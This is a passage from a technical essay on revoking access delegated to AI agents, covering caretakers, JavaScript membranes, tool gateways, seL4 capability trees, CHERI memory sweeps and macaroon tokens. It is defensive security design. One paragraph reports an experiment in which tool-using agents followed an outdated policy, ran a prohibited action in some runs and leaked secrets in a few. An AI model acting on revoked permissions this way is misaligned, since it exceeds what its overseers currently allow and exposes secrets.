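Ana calls `grant("planner", repo)` and `grant("release", repo)` and gives each agent the returned forwarder. The table now shows whom she gave access to and when, much as an ACL would, and `grants.get("planner").revoke()` cuts off the planner but not the release agent. The check in the third line prevents a second grant to the planner from overwriting the first entry, which would leave her unable to revoke a forwarder that still works.

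The table is accurate only if Ana makes every grant through it. It lists only the agents she dealt with herself, so it doesn't change when the planner passes its forwarder to the worker. The forwarder could record every request, but the record wouldn't show which agent made each one, because both use the same object. Redell noted that a caretaker could apply different rules to different callers if it could reliably tell them apart, but that its author would then be reinventing the system's own protection machinery. He suggested using several caretakers instead, each with its own set of rights.

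The planner can also make a caretaker for the worker, with its own table. That table would contain the worker's name, but Ana would have to get it from the agent she suspects.

The way references travel limits who can be missing from Ana's table. In an object-capability system, the planner can send the forwarder only to something it already has a reference to. Miller and colleagues point out that a transfer can therefore never connect two objects that no path connected before. If Ana starts the planner with references to only the worker and the repository, the forwarder can be passed only to the worker, whatever the worker can reach, and any helpers they create. Ana can therefore work out who could have access, though not who actually has it.

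Caretakers also keep access from different grantors separate. Redell showed that when a program has received the same object from two grantors, no list of programs to cut off can withdraw one grant without the other. With caretakers, switching off the planner's forwarder doesn't affect the worker's forwarder from the release agent. If Ana suspects the worker itself, she has to know about both forwarders to cut off its access.

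### Where caretakers fail

Suppose the repository also has an `openFolder` method, which returns an object for reading and writing one folder, and Ana adds this method to the forwarder in the same way as the other two. When the planner calls `openFolder`, the forwarder passes the request to the repository and returns a direct reference to the folder object. After Ana calls `revoke()`, the planner can't open any more folders, but it can still read and write the one it has already opened.

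JavaScript's built-in proxies can cause the same failure less visibly. If Ana uses `Proxy.revocable(repo, {})`, with no rules of her own, and the planner looks up `proxy.write`, it gets the repository's own function. If that function reaches the files through a private variable, the planner can save it before revocation and keep writing afterward. The functions in `makeCaretaker` avoid this because they look up `current` on every call. Ana can either forward only methods that return plain data, such as text, or wrap every object that comes back, which is what a membrane does.

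Switching off the caretaker affects only future requests. The planner still has any files it has read and can send them to others, and the lines it has written stay in the repository until Ana removes them. If one of the files contained a password for another system, Ana has to change that password.

**Crashes.** The caretaker above exists only in the memory of a running program. If that program crashes, the forwarder stops working and the planner loses access that Ana meant it to have. If the program saves its table to disk and rebuilds the caretakers after a restart, it can restore access that Ana revoked after the last save. The program must therefore save each revocation before telling Ana that it is complete.

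In the discussion that Karp started, Mark Miller compared how E and Waterken, two systems that pass references between machines, handle failures. In E, a reference breaks for good when its connection times out, and the holder uses a separate long-lived reference to get a new one. Ana's revocation would have to cover the long-lived reference too, or the planner could reconnect. Waterken hides crashes from the programmer, so a crashed machine looks like a slow one, and every message eventually arrives exactly once. A write that the planner sent before the revocation might arrive after it, so the caretaker has to check, when the request arrives, whether access is still on.

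If the caretaker runs on a computer that the planner's operator controls, the operator can extract the real reference from it. If it runs on Ana's computer, she can switch it off even when she has lost contact with the planner.

**Long chains.** If the planner wraps Ana's caretaker in its own for the worker, and the worker does the same for the formatting service, each request from the service passes through three caretakers. The service gets only the rights that all three allow, so if Ana limits hers to reading, the service can't write either. But the service also loses access if any of the three stops running. If each runs on a separate machine that works 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the service has access about 99.7% of the time. If the planner finishes its job and shuts down, its caretaker stops too, and the worker and the service lose access even though nobody revoked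 their access.

Agents can keep the chain short by passing on the same forwarder instead of wrapping it, but then the planner can't cut off the worker separately. Redell worried that following a long chain on every access could be prohibitively slow, and some later operating system kernels reduced this delay by caching the result. He also noticed that a grantor could create an endless loop by storing the wrong capability in a link. The code above can't form a loop, because `current` gets its value before the forwarder exists. If Ana adds a function to change `current`, she could accidentally point it at the forwarder, and the next read would call itself until the program failed.

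Karp lists cost, resource use, resilience and performance as concerns about caretakers for AI agents. He adds that agents work out their plans as they go, so nobody knows in advance which caretakers they will need, though an agent might be able to write its own. If the planner makes a mistake in a caretaker it writes for the worker, the worker would at worst get the planner's own forwarder, which Ana can still switch off.

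## Membranes: revoking everything reached through one grant

A caretaker leaks when the object behind it returns another object, as the `openFolder` example showed. The repository's `openBranch` method leaks in the same way, because it returns an object for one branch (a separate line of changes to the code). Van Cutsem and Miller point out that even a method that returns `this`, JavaScript's name for the object the method belongs to, gives the caller a direct reference to the object behind the caretaker.

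References can also leak in the other direction. If the planner gives the repository one of its own objects to call whenever a branch changes, the repository can keep calling that object with news of the branch after Ana has switched off the caretaker. The company Sandstorm (2015) describes both leaks in a comment in the source code of Cap'n Proto, a system it then maintained that lets programs on different machines call one another's objects.

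A membrane closes both leaks by wrapping every object that passes through it, in either direction, in a forwarder controlled by the same switch. Those forwarders also wrap whatever passes through them, so Ana doesn't have to list in advance everything the planner might reach. Mark Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, describes membranes with an example it credits to Marc Stiegler.

### One call through a membrane

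This JavaScript version covers looking up properties and calling methods:

```js
function makeMembrane(root) {
  let on = true;
  const outward = new WeakMap(); // what the planner gets for each object
  const inward = new WeakMap();  // what the repository gets for each object

  function cross(value, map, reverse) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) return value;  // text, numbers
    if (map.has(value)) return map.get(value);  // known, or going home
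    const act = (step) => {
      if (!on) throw new Error("revoked");
      let result;
      try { result = step(); }
      catch (e) { throw cross(e, map, reverse); }
      return cross(result, map, reverse);
    };
    const shadow = typeof value === "function" ? () => {} : {};
    const wrapper = new Proxy(shadow, {
      get: (_, name) => act(() => value[name]),
      apply: (_, self, args) => act(() => Reflect.apply(value,
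        cross(self, reverse, map),
        args.map(a => cross(a, reverse, map))))
    });
    map.set(value, wrapper);
    reverse.set(wrapper, value);
    return wrapper;
  }
  return { ref: cross(root, outward, inward), revoke() { on = false; } };
}
```

Ana calls `makeMembrane(repo)`, gives `ref` to the planner and keeps `revoke`. When the planner runs `ref.openBranch("main")`, JavaScript looks up the method and then calls it:

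1. The lookup triggers the wrapper's `get` function, which checks the switch, fetches the real `openBranch` and returns a wrapper for it.
2. The call triggers that second wrapper's `apply` function, which checks the switch again.
3. The arguments go inward. `"main"` is plain text, so `cross` returns it unchanged. An object would get its own wrapper, and the repository could use it only through the membrane.
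4. JavaScript also passes along the object on which the planner called the method, which is `ref`. The `inward` map has an entry for `ref`, so `cross` replaces it with the real repository.
5. The real method runs and returns the real branch.
6. The result goes outward. The `outward` map has no entry for this branch yet, so `cross` creates a wrapper, records it in both maps and returns it to the planner.

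If the method fails, `cross` wraps the error object too, because an error can contain a reference to the branch.

The membrane uses its `outward` map to give the planner the same wrapper each time it opens `main`. In JavaScript, `a === b` tests whether two references lead to the same object, and a proxy can't change the result. If the planner got a new wrapper each time, a program that compared the wrappers would conclude that they were different branches. The `inward` map is for objects that the planner passes back. If the planner calls `ref.merge(main)`, the repository needs its own branch object, which the membrane looks up in this map.

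The maps do the same for objects that start on the planner's side. If the planner registers a function to receive alerts and later asks the repository to remove it, the repository must get the same wrapper both times, or it won't find the function to remove.

Replacing a wrapper with the original skips the membrane's checks from then on. Yang (2013) explains that this is acceptable because only objects on the original's own side can get hold of it. However, Sandstorm warns that connections made this way can outlast revocation. Suppose the planner opens two branches, `draft` and `release`, and calls `draft.copyChangesTo(release)`. The repository unwraps both, so `draft` now has a direct reference to `release`. After Ana revokes the planner's access, `draft` still copies its changes, and anybody who can still write to `draft` can change `release`. To stop this, Ana would have to find the copying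 rule in the repository and delete it. Sandstorm still considers unwrapping the right choice in most cases, because programs commonly rely on recognising their own objects when they come back.

The switch is a single variable, `on`, which every wrapper checks. Setting it to `false` cuts off access through the wrappers to the repository, its branches and their files, whether the planner, the worker or the formatting service holds the wrapper. One of Ana's colleagues also loses access to a wrapped branch that the planner had lent them for a legitimate review.

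As with caretakers, Ana can avoid some of this over-revocation by giving each agent its own membrane. But separate membranes can't unwrap each other's wrappers. If the planner lends its wrapped branch to the release agent, and the release agent passes it to the repository, the second membrane wraps it again as a foreign object, so the repository receives a wrapper instead of its own branch. Cap'n Proto treats two membranes as the same one if they share a policy object, but this solves the problem only for agents that Ana is willing to put under one policy.

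Ana can't tell from the maps who holds the wrappers. She can't even list the objects that the planner has opened, because JavaScript provides no way to list the contents of a `WeakMap`. A membrane can keep a log of these objects, and the membrane in *Efficient Dynamic Access Analysis Using JavaScript Proxies* (2013) records the path by which a program reached each one. From such a log, Ana could learn that the planner had opened `release` and one of its files, but not which agent used the wrapper afterwards.

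### Narrowing access at the boundary

A membrane can also enforce rules, because every request passes through a wrapper. *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript* (2015) lists write protection alongside revocation as a use for membranes. If Ana adds a rule that allows only methods that read, it applies to the repository, each branch the planner opens and each file in those branches. A caretaker with only a `read` method would need a separate read-only version of every kind of object the repository can return.

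Somebody still has to decide which methods only read, because a rule at the boundary can check only a method's name and arguments. A membrane can easily refuse direct changes to an object's properties, but a method such as `merge` runs inside, where it can change anything.

Rules can also get narrower as a program goes deeper. In the 2013 design, each wrapper carries a contract that describes the paths a program may follow. If the contract allows `branches.draft.files`, reading `branches` returns a wrapper with the contract `draft.files`, and reading `draft` from that returns one with the contract `files`. This complicates the identity maps. If the planner can reach the same file by two paths with different contracts, the designer has to either give the file two wrappers, which breaks comparisons, or merge the contracts into one.

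Cap'n Proto lets the application set a policy for calls that cross the boundary. The policy can let each call proceed, make it fail or redirect it to another object. Sandstorm warns programmers not to redirect a call to the real object, because the call would then bypass the membrane and the objects in its arguments and results would not be wrapped.

### Frozen objects, memory and speed

Other code may depend on a frozen object's properties never changing, so JavaScript checks a proxy's results against its target, the object the proxy was created for. Van Cutsem and Miller's *Trustworthy Proxies* (2013) describes the design behind these checks.

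The checks can prevent a membrane from returning a wrapper. Suppose Ana's repository is frozen and its `settings` property contains another object. The membrane must return a wrapper for that object. If the proxy's target is the real repository, JavaScript compares the wrapper with the real settings object and throws an error because they differ. Returning the real object would pass the check but leak the object.

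The solution is a shadow target, a dummy object that serves as the proxy's official target. In the code above, it is the empty object or function called `shadow`. An empty object has no fixed properties, so the check has nothing to compare the wrapper with, and the proxy can return it. If the membrane also has to show that `settings` is fixed, it first copies the wrapped property onto the shadow. *The concepts driving a membrane*, part of the es-membrane library's documentation, explains that a proxy for a function needs a function as its shadow and a proxy for an array needs an array.

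Shadow targets make a membrane harder to write. A proxy passes any operation that the programmer hasn't handled to its target, which is now the shadow. The programmer therefore has to write a handler for every operation, as a participant explains in *Help wanted*, a discussion between JavaScript's designers and users. The short version above lacks some of these handlers, so assigning a property to a wrapper changes only the shadow. Van Cutsem and Miller's version handles every operation in about the same length by making the handler itself a proxy, so that one function receives them all.

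A `WeakMap` doesn't prevent its keys from being garbage-collected, so the maps needn't grow forever. Revocation should also free the objects behind the membrane. The code above doesn't do this, because each wrapper refers directly to its real object and the planner can keep the wrapper. In a better version, wrappers find their objects through the maps, and `revoke` discards the maps as well as setting `on` to `false`.

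There are few measurements of the overhead of membranes. A participant in another design discussion, *On notification proxies*, argued that shadow targets double the number of objects a program has to create for its wrappers. Van Cutsem and Miller found that proxies did not measurably slow down ordinary objects, but they published no benchmarks for membranes because their prototypes didn't yet perform the invariant checks. They expected the overhead to be acceptable if membranes separated large parts of a program. The LavaMoat project, which limits what third-party packages can do inside a JavaScript program, has an experimental membrane called *cytoplasm*. Its developers call it "too slow to be practical" and say that nobody has audited it. For Ana's agents, a wrapper's delay would probably be small compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next step.

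*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) specifies the membrane and caretaker patterns and gives machine-checked proofs that hold even when the surrounding code is untrusted. The proofs don't cover a library that fails to wrap errors, because it would not meet such a specification.

### References from elsewhere

Like a caretaker, a membrane controls only what passes through it. If the planner also has the repository's access key, or got a direct reference to a branch from the release agent, it can still use either one after Ana revokes the membrane.

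References can also get around a membrane through variables shared within a single program. Code on both sides of a JavaScript membrane normally shares built-in objects, and if either side can change them, it can leave a reference there for the other to collect. The usual remedy is to make the shared objects unchangeable or give each side its own. Secure ECMAScript, a hardened form of JavaScript, does this, and the Endo project maintains an implementation. A membrane also doesn't stop untrusted code in the same program from using up the program's memory or running an endless loop.

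### Membranes in use

Firefox puts scripts from different websites into separate compartments. When a script gets a reference to an object in another compartment, it receives a "cross-compartment wrapper", and Firefox's security rules decide what the script may do with it. Google's Caja used membranes to embed other people's code in web pages. Salesforce instead uses a membrane to detect when a program changes its data, so that the page can update.

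These membranes all work inside one program. Cap'n Proto's membranes can separate programs on different machines, which is closer to Ana's situation. In later versions, a caller waiting for an answer gets an error when somebody revokes the membrane, but the object on the other side may still finish the work. So the planner could get an error for a write that succeeded.

### When a tool gateway is a membrane

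Many companies route their agents' tool calls through a gateway, a program that checks each call and forwards it. Ana can cut off the planner at the gateway, as she can with a caretaker. Whether this also cuts off access to what the planner obtained through the gateway depends on how the gateway handles tool results.

Suppose the planner asks the repository for a link to share a folder, and the repository returns a web address that contains a secret key. Anyone with the address can open the folder, which makes the address a bearer token. If the gateway passes it on unchanged, the planner can send it to the formatting service, and the link still works after Ana blocks the planner at the gateway. The same applies to a login session identifier or a new access token in a tool's answer.

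JavaScript membranes let text through unwrapped because, in a language with unforgeable references, text gives its reader information but no access to objects. Text from a tool call can give access, because it may contain keys. A tool's results usually reach a language model as text, so a gateway that copied the JavaScript rule would let them through unwrapped, including any keys.

To act as a membrane, the gateway has to replace each link, session identifier or token with a substitute that works only at the gateway. It needs the same two maps, one from real values to substitutes and one back, so that it can swap in the real value when the planner sends a substitute in a later call. It also has to replace values that the planner supplies. If the planner gives the repository a web address for alerts, the repository should get an address at the gateway instead, or it will keep sending alerts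 to the planner after the revocation. Ana can then cut off all of this access by disabling the planner's substitutes.

A membrane is harder to build for text than for objects, because the gateway has to recognise which pieces of text give access. That is simple when a tool returns a field labelled "token", and difficult when a key appears in the middle of a file. Replacing every web address would be safer, but it would break ordinary links in documentation and send every download through the gateway. The gateway also can't detect when an agent no longer has a piece of text, so its maps grow until it removes old entries by some other rule.

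Recent designs for securing agents mostly focus on tool calls. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its framework gives each agent signed capabilities that specify a tool, the permitted arguments, a type of operation (read, write or execute) and an expiry time. Before each call, the system checks that the agent has an unexpired capability that allows the tool, arguments and operation. If the planner had permission to request the share link, these checks would allow the request, but they don't cover the link that comes back. The framework also limits which tool may follow which within one run. That could stop the planner from creating a link and then sending an email, but it wouldn't stop the worker from sending the email in a separate run.

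*AgentBound* (2025) restricts the tools themselves. Each MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, has a manifest of the permissions it needs, such as outgoing network access or file reading, and the system denies everything else by default. This limits the damage a malicious tool can do, but a well-behaved repository tool would still need permission to create share links.

*Agent libOS* (2026) instead checks authority whenever an agent performs an operation. The runtime allows an operation only if the agent's capabilities, the limits on its task and its remaining budget all permit it, and separately checks whether information may flow to the destination. If the planner could reach the network only through this runtime, blocking the planner there would stop it from using the share link, even though nobody had replaced the link. The formatting service runs outside the runtime, so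 the information-flow check would have to stop the link from being sent to it.

*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that comes closer to wrapping. It gives the model handles in place of general access to tools. Each handle is tied to one tool, resource, effect and phase of the work. When a trusted event closes the grant, PORTICO removes the handle from the tools it offers the model on its next turn. It also rejects the old handle if the model tries to use it again, since the handle may still be in the text of the model's earlier turns. PORTICO would work as a membrane for Ana's share link if it also turned the link into a handle.

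*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), an experiment with agent memory, gives some evidence that checking calls alone is not enough. Agents with tools received an old policy that allowed a dangerous action, such as running arbitrary code, although a newer policy prohibited it. When only the tool was guarded, the agents used it in 62 of 360 runs, and in seven of those a secret reached a report or an outside destination. When a filter removed revoked policies from what the memory returned, the agents used the tool in eight runs, and there were no confirmed leaks.

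The old policies in that experiment were instructions and contained no keys. A gateway that replaced every link and token would have passed them on unchanged, so Ana would also need a filter for outdated instructions.

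## Revocation in capability kernels and capability hardware

Ana has to set up a caretaker or a membrane before she hands out access. An operating system that stores every capability itself can revoke access without either, because it can find the copies and delete them.

seL4 works this way. It is a microkernel, which means that only a very small core runs with full control of the hardware, while device drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the core at about 10,000 lines of code. Programs never hold seL4 capabilities in their own memory. The kernel keeps them in tables of slots, and a program refers to a capability by the address of its slot. To copy one, a program has to ask the kernel, which records where the copy came from.

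### The derivation tree

The seL4 kernel records which capabilities were derived from which in a capability derivation tree (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026, *seL4 Reference Manual*). When a program derives a new capability from an old one, the kernel usually makes the new one a child of the old. The tree is part of the slot tables, so the kernel needs no extra memory for it.

Suppose Ana's repository is a server program on a computer that runs seL4, and that all her agents run on the same computer, including a formatting program. The repository receives requests through an endpoint, a kernel object that carries messages between programs. Ana's control program sets up access as follows:

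1. It creates the endpoint from unused memory and receives the original capability, which carries every right: receiving messages, sending them, and passing capabilities along inside them.
2. It mints two capabilities that can only send. Minting makes a new capability with the same rights as the old one or fewer. If a program asks for more, the kernel silently reduces the request. Each new capability gets a badge, a number that the kernel attaches to every message sent through it. The control program keeps both, with badges 7 and 8.
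3. It gives the planner a copy of the capability with badge 7 and the release agent a copy of the one with badge 8.
4. The planner sends a copy of its capability to the worker in a message, and the worker sends one to the formatting program.

The tree now looks like this:

```
original capability (Ana)
├── badge 7 (Ana)
│   ├── planner's copy
│   ├── worker's copy
│   └── formatting program's copy
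└── badge 8 (Ana)
    └── release agent's copy
```

The planner can pass on its capability only through a channel for which it holds the "grant" right. Ana could have prevented step 4 by giving the planner channels without that right.

The kernel's rights are too coarse to limit an agent to one folder, so the repository server has to do that. When a message arrives with badge 7, the server looks up what badge 7 may do. A copied capability keeps its badge, so the worker's requests also arrive with badge 7, and the server can't tell them from the planner's. To give the worker less authority than the planner, somebody must either ask Ana's program for a new badge or put a forwarder between the worker and the server.

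Ana can now revoke access by calling revoke on a capability she kept:

| Ana's program calls revoke on | The kernel deletes | Ana keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Badge 7 | The copies held by the planner, the worker and the formatting program | Badge 7, and everything under badge 8 |
| The original | Both badged capabilities and all four copies | The original |

As with a caretaker, Ana can revoke the formatting program's copy without knowing it exists. Revoke leaves the capability it starts from in place, so if her investigation clears the planner, she can give it a new copy of badge 7.

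The kernel finds every copy in order to delete it, but it doesn't give Ana a list, so she can cut off everybody under badge 7 without learning who they were. None of the nine methods that Grosvenor and Walker describe for managing capabilities returns a capability's descendants.

A message the planner has started to send may still be waiting at the endpoint when the planner's capability is deleted. seL4 has a separate call that cancels waiting messages with a given badge, so Ana's program should use both revocation and this call.

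Revocation can also remove more or less than Ana expects. When the kernel deletes the last capability to an object, it destroys the object, and if that object is a table of capabilities, it deletes the capabilities in it too. But if she revokes a page table, the structure that makes pages of memory visible to a program, the kernel removes the pages from the program's view and leaves the program's capabilities to them, so the program could make them visible again through another page table.

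### Why the planner can't revoke the worker's copy

The worker received its copy from the planner, but the two copies are siblings in the tree. An ordinary original capability can have only one level of derived capabilities beneath it, so a copy of a derived capability becomes its sibling. Badges give endpoints one extra level, but Ana's program has already used it. If the planner calls revoke on its own copy, the worker keeps its access.

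In *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, a post on the seL4 mailing list, Jones asked why seL4 limits the levels of derived capabilities. In Jones's example, program A passes a capability to B, which passes it to C, and B has no easy way to track or revoke the copies that C makes. An early version of seL4 had allowed up to 128 levels. Gerwin Klein replied that for some kinds of capability the kernel had run out of bits to store the depth, and that nobody had yet come up with a design that needed more levels. Elphinstone (2015) added that the early version's use case had been running a modified Linux on top of seL4, a task that newer processors handle better in hardware.

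Gernot Heiser (2015) argued that a clean capability system lets any program substitute a stand-in for a real object without other programs noticing. If programs can derive capabilities from an original but not from a copy, they can tell the two apart. He also complained that seL4 had a limit of two, citing an old rule of thumb that the only sensible limits in a design are zero, one and infinity.

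The flat tree is convenient for Ana because one call reaches the whole chain. But the planner has to build its own caretaker to dismiss a worker without help from Ana's program.

### Long revocations

A revoke call takes longer the more descendants a capability has, because the kernel deletes them one at a time. If the planner and its helpers have made 10,000 copies, the kernel must clear 10,000 slots, and more if clearing one destroys a table that holds other capabilities.

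Long revocations are awkward for seL4, which runs mostly with interrupts disabled. An interrupt is a signal from a device that needs attention, and a computer that controls a vehicle can't keep its sensors waiting during a long cleanup. Almost all kernel operations are short enough to avoid this problem. According to Klein and colleagues, the exceptions are setting up objects, destroying them and revoking capabilities, whose running times have either no fixed limit or a very large one.

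The kernel therefore splits a revocation into small steps, each of which leaves its records consistent. After each step it checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it abandons the call, handles the interrupt and restarts the call, which continues from where it stopped. When the kernel pauses halfway through destroying an object, it stores its progress in the object itself or in the last capability to it, which Klein and colleagues call a "zombie". If another program tries to use the object in the meantime, the kernel continues destroying it.

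So the revocation is complete only when the call returns. During a pause, the worker may have lost its copy while the formatting program can still send requests. The formatting program could even make another copy under badge 7, which the kernel would also have to delete.

A revoke call stops before it has finished if it deletes either the program that made the call or the storage that holds the capability it started from, since deleting that storage also removes its authority to continue. Grosvenor and Walker tell programmers to design their systems so that neither can happen. In Ana's case, the control program's tables should never be beneath anything it might revoke.

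### What the proofs cover

seL4 is unusual in having machine-checked proofs of its behaviour. The central one concerns a specification, written in mathematical logic, that describes what each kernel operation does. The proof shows that the C code can do only what the specification allows. Since revocation is part of the specification, a bug in the C code can't make the kernel skip the worker's copy and report success. A further step checks that the compiled program matches the C code, so a faulty compiler can't introduce the bug either.

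Other proofs show that, under the specification, no program in a correctly configured system can change data without write access to it or read data without read access. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper* lists three assumptions behind the proofs: the hardware behaves as expected, the specification means what people think it means, and the proof checker is correct. In 2014, Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the hand-written assembly code, the startup code and the management of the processor's caches were correct. Their proofs covered a single processor core on two Arm architectures, and coverage still differs between types of processor.

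The proofs guarantee that a revocation is complete once it finishes, but they don't limit how long it takes. A separate analysis once set hard upper limits on how long every kernel call could take on an older Arm processor. The seL4 Foundation reports that this work has lapsed because Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings it needs. The Foundation hopes to redo it for RISC-V, an open processor design.

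The proofs also don't cover whether Ana made the right grants. If her program gave both agents copies of badge 7, revoking it would correctly delete both copies.

### Kernels that leave the copies in place

A kernel can also disable capabilities without finding them. KeyKOS, a commercial system from the 1980s, and its research successor EROS did this in two ways.

The first uses version numbers. The kernel stores a number with each object and writes the same number into each capability for it. It compares the two before carrying out a request. To revoke, it raises the object's number, so every existing capability stops matching. This takes one change however many copies exist, and the revoked copies can stay where they are. As with Redell's change of identifier, Ana then has to issue new capabilities to the holders she wants to keep. *Coyotos update/question* describes a related arrangement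 in Coyotos, a successor to EROS. Each capability points to a table entry, which points to the object. The entry lets the kernel detect capabilities that still refer to an object after it has left memory.

The second is Redell's forwarder. Miller and colleagues report that KeyKOS and EROS both cached the destination of a chain of forwarders to avoid following the chain on every access. When the grantor switches off a forwarder, the kernel must therefore also clear the cached destination, or the program could continue to use it.

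| Method | Work when revoking | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's tree | One deletion for each descendant | Everyone whose copy descends from the chosen capability |
| Version number | One change to the object | Everyone with a capability to the object |
| Cached forwarder | One change, plus clearing remembered results | Everyone who uses that forwarder |

### Several kernels on one machine

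A single kernel becomes a bottleneck on a chip with hundreds of processor cores. *SemperOS* (Hille, Asmussen and colleagues, 2019) divides the cores into groups and gives each group its own kernel, which manages the capabilities of the programs in that group. When a capability passes from one group to another, the kernels exchange messages, and the capability tree is then split between them.

Suppose Ana's program runs under kernel A, the planner under B and the worker under C, and that the tree records each copy beneath the one it came from, without seL4's limit on depth. To revoke the planner's access, A must message B, and B must message C. If B deletes the planner's copy immediately, it loses the link to the worker's copy, which then survives with no kernel responsible for deleting it. If the planner sends out a new copy while A's message is on its way, that copy can survive too. A safe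 procedure first marks each capability so that it can't be copied, then sends the request onward, and deletes the capability only after all the replies have come back. A long chain that crosses back and forth between kernels needs a message and a reply for every crossing.

Hille and colleagues ran 512 copies of an application on 576 cores and measured a parallel efficiency (speed relative to perfect scaling) of 70% to 78%. The operating system used the other 11% of the cores. These figures describe whole applications and don't measure how long a revocation takes.

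The procedure also assumes that every kernel replies and that every reply is accurate. A kernel that replied "deleted" but kept its copy would defeat the revocation. These assumptions are reasonable for kernels that the same people installed on the same chip.

### Finding capabilities in ordinary memory

CHERI, short for Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions, builds capabilities into the processor. A normal pointer is a number that gives a location in memory. In a CHERI processor, each pointer is a capability that also specifies the limits of the memory region it can access and the operations it allows there. A hidden tag marks the pointer as genuine, and the processor blocks the use of any pointer without one.

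Programs keep CHERI capabilities in their own memory, mixed in with other data, and copy them without involving the kernel. This makes CHERI fast, because accesses need no table lookup, but it also means there is no derivation tree. *PoisonCap* (2026) gives this decentralised design as the reason revocation is hard on CHERI.

CHERI's designers needed revocation for a problem inside a single program. Programs written in C or C++ ask for a block of memory, use it and free it, and the system then gives the same block to another part of the program. If the first part still has a pointer to the block, it can read or change whatever is there now. Suppose a formatting program frees the block that held Ana's file and later stores a password in it. An attacker who controls the old pointer can read the password. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) points out that a CHERI capability doesn't record whether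 its object still exists, so it remains valid after the program frees the memory.

A system called CHERIvoke introduced the usual remedy, and Cornucopia and Cornucopia Reloaded developed it for general-purpose operating systems. *CHERI-D* (2026) describes the procedure in Cornucopia Reloaded:

1. When the program frees a block, the allocator, which hands out memory, puts it in quarantine instead of reusing it.
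2. The allocator marks the block in a revocation bitmap, which has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory.
3. When the quarantined memory reaches a set share of the heap, typically 25%, the allocator asks for a sweep. The heap is the memory from which programs request blocks.
4. The sweep goes through the program's memory looking for tagged capabilities. If a capability refers to a marked block, the sweep clears its tag, and the processor will no longer accept it.
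5. The allocator takes the swept blocks out of quarantine and can reuse them.

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that in CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, a layer around the allocator performs steps 1 to 3 and the kernel performs step 4. The sweep is reliable because every genuine pointer has a tag and a plain number that happens to look like an address does not, so the sweep can find every pointer without mistaking numbers for pointers.

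### What a sweep costs

The bitmap uses one bit for every 128 bits of memory, so a heap of 1,000 MB needs a bitmap of under 8 MB. The quarantine takes up much more memory, since up to 250 MB of that heap can sit in it unused.

The time depends on how often the program frees memory and how much memory the sweep has to read. If the program frees 1 MB blocks, one sweep covers 250 of them, whereas sweeping after every block would take 250 sweeps. Cornucopia can run that way, but *PICASSO* (2026) describes the slowdown as severe, and *FRESCO* (2026) calls it prohibitive. Raising the limit from 25% to 50% would halve the number of sweeps, but it would leave more memory idle and let old pointers keep working for longer. Programs that constantly allocate and free memory fill the quarantine quickly and are affected most.

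In seL4, the work of revoking a capability grows with the number of copies, but a CHERI sweep has to search the program's memory however many old pointers it contains.

Cornucopia also had to pause the whole program during part of its work. Reloaded largely removes these pauses with help from the processor. Each page of memory has a record of the last sweep that covered it. If the program tries to load a capability from a page that the current sweep hasn't reached, the processor stops the load and calls the kernel, which can check the page before the program continues.

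In both systems, an old pointer still works on the quarantined block until the sweep finishes. The password in the example is safe, because the allocator won't store it there before the sweep, but the program can still read and change the old contents. *CHERI-D* treats this gap as a real weakness and cites earlier work arguing that only closing it eliminates the problem.

Newer designs try to sweep less. PICASSO, which describes sweeping as CHERI's most contested feature, ties each capability to the allocation it came from and lets the system mark that allocation as invalid. Freeing a block takes one change instead of a search, much like switching off a forwarder. PICASSO removes the quarantine but still needs occasional sweeps. The processor keeps the results of recent validity checks in a buffer for speed, so after each change, *FRESCO* explains, the allocator must issue an instruction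 that empties the buffer. KeyKOS and EROS had to clear their stored results for the same reason.

### Freed memory and unwanted holders

None of these sweeps would let Ana revoke only the planner's access. The program triggers a sweep by freeing memory, and the sweep clears the tag on every pointer to the freed block. If the planner and the release agent both had a capability to the same block in one program, the bitmap could mark the block but not the planner. Ana could move her data to a new block, give the release agent a capability to that one and free the old block. The planner might still read the old block until the sweep was over, and Ana would have to give a new capability to everyone whose access she wanted to keep.

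*Capstone* (2023) proposes capability hardware that does let a program revoke access from unwanted holders. It adds "linear" capabilities, which have no overlapping copies, so only the program holding one can reach that memory. That program can pass the capability to another and revoke it at any time, which ends the other program's access immediately. A parent process could lend memory to an agent this way and take it back without trusting the agent. However, linear capabilities cannot be copied freely, and free copying makes ordinary CHERI pointers easy to use.

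seL4 can delete every copy because copies exist only in its slots, and a CHERI sweep can invalidate every old pointer because the tags show where they are. Ana's real formatting service runs on another company's computers, where neither method can reach. Suppose the worker has an seL4 capability to a network program, which sends the repository's access key to the company. Revoking the worker's capability stops its requests to the network program, but the company still has the key. The key is plain text with no tag, and it may also be in a log file or a backup. Ana can ask the company to delete it, but she can't check that it has. To be sure, she has to make the repository refuse the key, as she must with any token that travels outside a kernel.

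## Tokens that carry their own delegation chain

Refusing a shared key locks out everyone who uses it, so Ana could give each agent its own key. But then the planner would have to ask the repository for another key whenever it added a helper. Karp calls such tokens opaque, because a holder who wants to pass on less authority than it has must ask the issuer to exchange the token for a weaker one. Signed and hashed tokens allow offline delegation, in which the holder adds a restriction to the token, updates its cryptographic proof and passes on the result without contacting the issuer.

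### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (2014), by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, introduced a token of this kind for web and cloud services. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is an HMAC, a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but the key can't be derived from it.

Suppose the repository issues a macaroon to Ana, and her agents pass it down the chain. The repository chooses a secret root key K and an identifier, `m71`, and each restriction then changes the signature:

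```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "m71")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation in {read, write}")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "path in docs/")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "path = docs/guide.md")
```

1. The repository gives Ana the identifier and s0, which together allow every operation.
2. Ana adds the caveat about operations, computes s1 and gives the planner the identifier, the caveat and s1.
3. The planner adds the folder caveat and gives the worker both caveats and s2.
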